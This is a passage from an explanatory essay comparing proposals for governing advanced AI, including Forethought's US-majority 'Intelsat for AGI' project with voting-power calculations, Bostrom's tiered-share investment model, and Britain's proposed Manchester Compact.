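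Ireland found a better way to use an assembly's advice, by putting it to a referendum. After an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, parliament called a vote, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed. The assembly helped politicians face a question they had avoided for decades, while the whole electorate made the binding decision. This does not always work. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that had grown out of another assembly, although the government had altered that assembly's wording.

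A more modest rule is that whoever receives the recommendations must answer them. In German-speaking Belgium, elected politicians keep the final say, but parliament has to debate an assembly's proposals and give reasons for rejecting any. A company could promise to do the same. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta said it would publish more about what it does with its forums' findings, and the researchers planned calls to tell past participants how the company had responded. Meta credits an earlier forum with a direct role in a tool that automatically detects speech in its virtual worlds. But nobody outside the company can make it keep its promise, and muting rude users costs it far less than delaying a model would.

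In July 2026, campaigners proposed a similar arrangement for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. The proposal draws on a collection of more than 80 public discussions of AI with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The Global Assembly used the same docking metaphor for its link to the climate conference, which failed partly because nobody at the conference had agreed to it. Even if the link to the Global Dialogue worked, the Dialogue cannot give orders, and there is no worldwide electorate that could vote in a referendum as Ireland's did.

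## Intelsat for AGI and voting weighted by investment

A country that leads in AI can ignore both a citizens' assembly and a General Assembly resolution. It might accept an international body's decisions more readily if it held most of the votes. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes such a body in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found a joint project to build AGI, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. The plan is based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

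### How Intelsat divided its votes

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But it wanted a quick success that would win friends in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network serving only rich countries. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat.

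The American government had decided early on to keep the talks out of the UN. It expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there, and developing countries to ask for one vote per state.

Intelsat instead weighted votes by expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% at the start and at least 50.5% however many countries joined. (The first figure is probably a mistake for 61%, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce 61% to 50.6% but 60.1% to just under half.) The United States could block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European members had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. In practice,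 most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for early control. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40% and created an assembly where each state had one vote. The Soviet Union started a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after cables and regional satellites took much of its business.

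### The plan for AGI

Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

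| Who would hold the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who could buy it in stages | 23% |

Votes would be in proportion to equity, except that companies and individuals would get profits without votes.

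Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a developer would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. That limit is about 2,000 times what Covenant-72B used, so volunteers could keep training models without approval for some time. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

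Half the computers would be in the United States. To stop the American government from taking over once AGI existed, every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and nobody could unlock the weights without the consent of six founders.

A non-member country would be in good standing if it trained no model above the limit without permission and did not attack members. It would receive some of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would end AI-related trade with non-members that were not in good standing.

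### Who would have the power?

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts the members in each whose departure would make the proposal fail. A member's index is its share of these decisive votes. In the earlier example of countries with 49, 49 and 2 votes, each country has an index of one third.

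Most decisions in Forethought's plan need a simple majority. The United States has 52% of the vote, so it can pass or block these decisions alone. This gives it a voting power index of 100% and every other member an index of zero.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include which company gets the contract, what values the AI should have, when to release a model and which countries are in good standing. The United States can block these decisions because the other countries together have only 48% of the votes, but it needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass them. Forethought's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to agree, but the draft treaty leaves this condition out.

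If only founders vote yes, they reach 67%, just above the 66.7% they need, so all nine have to agree. (They could do without a founder that had less than a third of a percentage point.) Forethought does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. With equal shares of just under 1.9% each, a major decision would need these votes from other countries:

| Smaller founders that join the United States | Their combined votes | Needed from other countries |
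|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.0% | None |
| 7 | 65.1% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| 4 or fewer | 59.5% or less | The proposal fails, for lack of founders |

All this assumes that every share carries a vote, which would not be true at first. Nobody would yet have bought the 23% for sale, and any shares that companies bought would never carry votes. It is also unclear whether countries that had not joined could vote with their part of the reserved 10%. If at least 22% of the equity has no vote, the American 52% is at least two thirds of the voting equity, since 52 is two thirds of 78.

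What happens then depends on the wording of the rule. The next table assumes that only founders have votes.

| Rule for major decisions | Who must agree with the United States | US index | Index of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the available votes (draft treaty) | Nobody | 100% | 0% |
| The same, plus six of the nine founders (main proposal) | Any five founders | 25% | 9.4% |
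| Two thirds of all equity, including shares with no vote | All eight founders | 11% | 11% |

In the second row, 93 combinations can pass a proposal. The United States is decisive in all 93, and each of the other founders is decisive in 35. The American index is therefore 93 out of 373, or 25%. In the third row, shares without a vote work like votes against, which gives every founder a veto.

The condition on founders would still matter after other countries had bought in. If those countries held the whole 33% with full voting rights and always voted together, the United States and this bloc would each have an index of about 49% under the draft treaty, and the eight smaller founders would have less than 2% between them. If six founders also had to agree, each of the eight would have 7.6%, compared with about 20% for the United States and 19% for the bloc. America's allies should therefore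 insist on restoring that missing sentence to the treaty.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, although Britain and Australia, for example, often side with the United States. It also leaves out power that doesn't come from votes, such as hosting half the computers.

### The case against a vote for everyone

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts its argument for a small group from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice. If its AI improved itself quickly enough, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other army and prevent anyone from building a rival. Forethought does not know how likely this is but thinks the stakes justify planning for it.

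Forethought's first objection to giving everyone a vote in such a project is that the United States would have to give up too much power. Pressing for a global vote might lead the country to build AGI alone, which could end in rule by one person.

Forethought also thinks a global vote would add fairly little to a coalition of democracies. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. The nine founders have about 770 million people, so including everyone else would multiply the number represented by about eleven.

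By this way of counting, however, rule by 10,000 people would be halfway between a dictatorship and a vote by a hundred million people. Forethought can reply that it is measuring moral diversity, and that a few hundred million people already hold most of the views that matter. But the nine countries are not a random sample of humanity. None is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. The last elevenfold increase, from the population of these countries to all of humanity, matters most to the 7.4 billion people it would include.

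The third argument concerns public opinion. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of the note posted on a forum, the 31% figure covers all the proposed founders except New Zealand.

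The figures appear to come from the survey in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's summary figure is much lower, a median of 31% across all 24 countries, ranging from 85% in India to 8% in Sweden. Forethought probably weighted the countries by population, and India has more than 40% of the people in the 24. Weighting by population is reasonable for a vote in which everyone takes part, but it means the 64% largely reflects opinion in India, which has held competitive elections for decades. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested, unprompted, replacing it with something undemocratic.

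Forethought opposes one vote per state because people in small countries would have far more voting power than Americans. It says that people in around 100 countries would have at least 100 times as much. The number is closer to 60 among UN members, but the imbalance still exists. Forethought also opposes weighting votes by population, because after AGI a country might create huge numbers of digital citizens, or raise children with robots, to take control. It prefers fixed weights, but admits that these could become very disproportionate over time.

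Forethought's own voting weights are disproportionate to population from the start. If the reserved shares carried votes and India bought no others, India's 1.46 billion people would have about 1% of the votes. An American would have more than 200 times the voting power of an Indian. Forethought calls this kind of imbalance arbitrary and undemocratic when it favours small states.

### Could the coalition prevent a dictatorship?

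Forethought mainly wants several governments in charge so that one bad leader cannot take over. It supports this with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If n leaders would have to conspire to take control, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

The voting rules determine n. The United States can pass ordinary decisions alone, so n is 1 and the risk is still 20%. The same is true of major decisions under the draft treaty, as long as only the founders have votes. If six founders must agree, n is 6 and the model gives a risk of less than 0.01%. But the model assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently, and democracies that share news, fears and political movements may turn authoritarian together.

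Some readers of the forum version wanted power spread more widely. One preferred to design global governance to survive many failures at once instead of relying on a single project. Another wanted governments to support training on many small computers owned by many people. That would fit the bottom-up model, but this kind of training is still far behind what the leading companies can do.

### The countries left out

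Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It argues that this may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, but concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. It calls the plan unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details.

The defence is reasonable if the alternative is a purely American project, since including eight more governments is better than including none. It is a weaker reason for other countries to obey. They would have to accept a limit on training that they had not agreed to, and the members would decide whether they were in good standing. In return they would get a promise from the project about their sovereignty, but in Forethought's own scenario the project might become too powerful for anyone to enforce that promise.

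India, which has almost twice as many people as the nine founders combined, has asked for a more inclusive arrangement. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, according to Deccan Herald. Trump boycotted the summit, and his government had already rejected centralised international control of AI.

China could buy shares, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The Soviet Union could accept having a small satellite network of its own, because coming second in satellites did not threaten its survival. A country that expected the winner in AGI to dominate the world would have much stronger reasons to race, steal the model's weights or attack the data centres. Partly for this reason, Forethought proposes offering non-members a share of the benefits.

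The promise to renegotiate is also weaker than it was in 1964. Intelsat's smaller members expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position in the later talks. Forethought's treaty would be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might have an overwhelming lead, and the country with most of the votes would have little reason to give any up. The plan could make the American advantage permanent, whereas under the Baruch Plan the United States would eventually have handed its advantage over.

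That also makes the US government more likely to accept the proposal. The United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure supplies of chips and the Dutch machines that make them. Its allies could threaten to withhold those supplies if it refused to join. Forethought says such threats are far from likely today but could become realistic if governments came to believe AGI was close.

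### Buying a vote on the stock market

An international project might not need a treaty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people, pension funds and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. The government of the country where a company is based, probably the United States, would regulate it and promise not to nationalise it. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

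Different shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustrative example, anyone can buy class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have 10 votes and class C shares 1,000, and both could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 90% of the shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, the holders of class C would get 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes.

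Bostrom argues that this would still be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American project in which every citizen had an equal stake would have a coefficient of 0.96. By the same measure, Forethought's project would have about 0.94 if only the founding countries had votes and each country's citizens shared its votes equally.

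The order reverses if we compare how much control the 1% of humanity with the most control would have. If Americans shared control equally, that 1% would have about 24% of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger part of its shares, so they could have half the votes or more in Bostrom's company. Many small investors would also leave voting to fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

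Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence and calls this unfortunate, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Charities, religious organisations or governments could buy shares for them. He doubts that the UN could run a competitive project, because it would be slow, hard to fund and hard to keep secure with staff from nearly 200 countries. His model's main advantage over Forethought's is that it needs no new institution and could start at once. It would give investors a reason to want AGI sooner, and the people most likely to want a delay are those who gain least from the profits.

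### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed international AI rules that would not change ownership. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his "Manchester Compact" would have four safeguards. People must be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check their work. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

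Burnham wants the G20 to sign the compact at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together have roughly four fifths of the world's people. They include China, India and Brazil, none of which would be a founder of Forethought's project. The G20 decides by consensus, without weighted votes, so the United States could block the compact as easily as it could block a major decision in Intelsat for AGI.

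In September 2026 the American government said it would ask the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI, Stan reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Stan notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, although national governments cite its wording when they act at home. Later that month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He and President Xi Jinping still disagreed when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

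Britain therefore also talks of a "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Countries that agreed could go ahead without the rest, but the rules would not bind an American company at home unless the United States joined. The coalition could still set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets. If it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, it would also have some influence over chip supply. Forethought's plan starts similarly, with a group of democracies that agree among themselves before they approach the United States.

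Few people know what form the compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting. Burnham was expected to begin private talks rather than make a big announcement at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. He has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.
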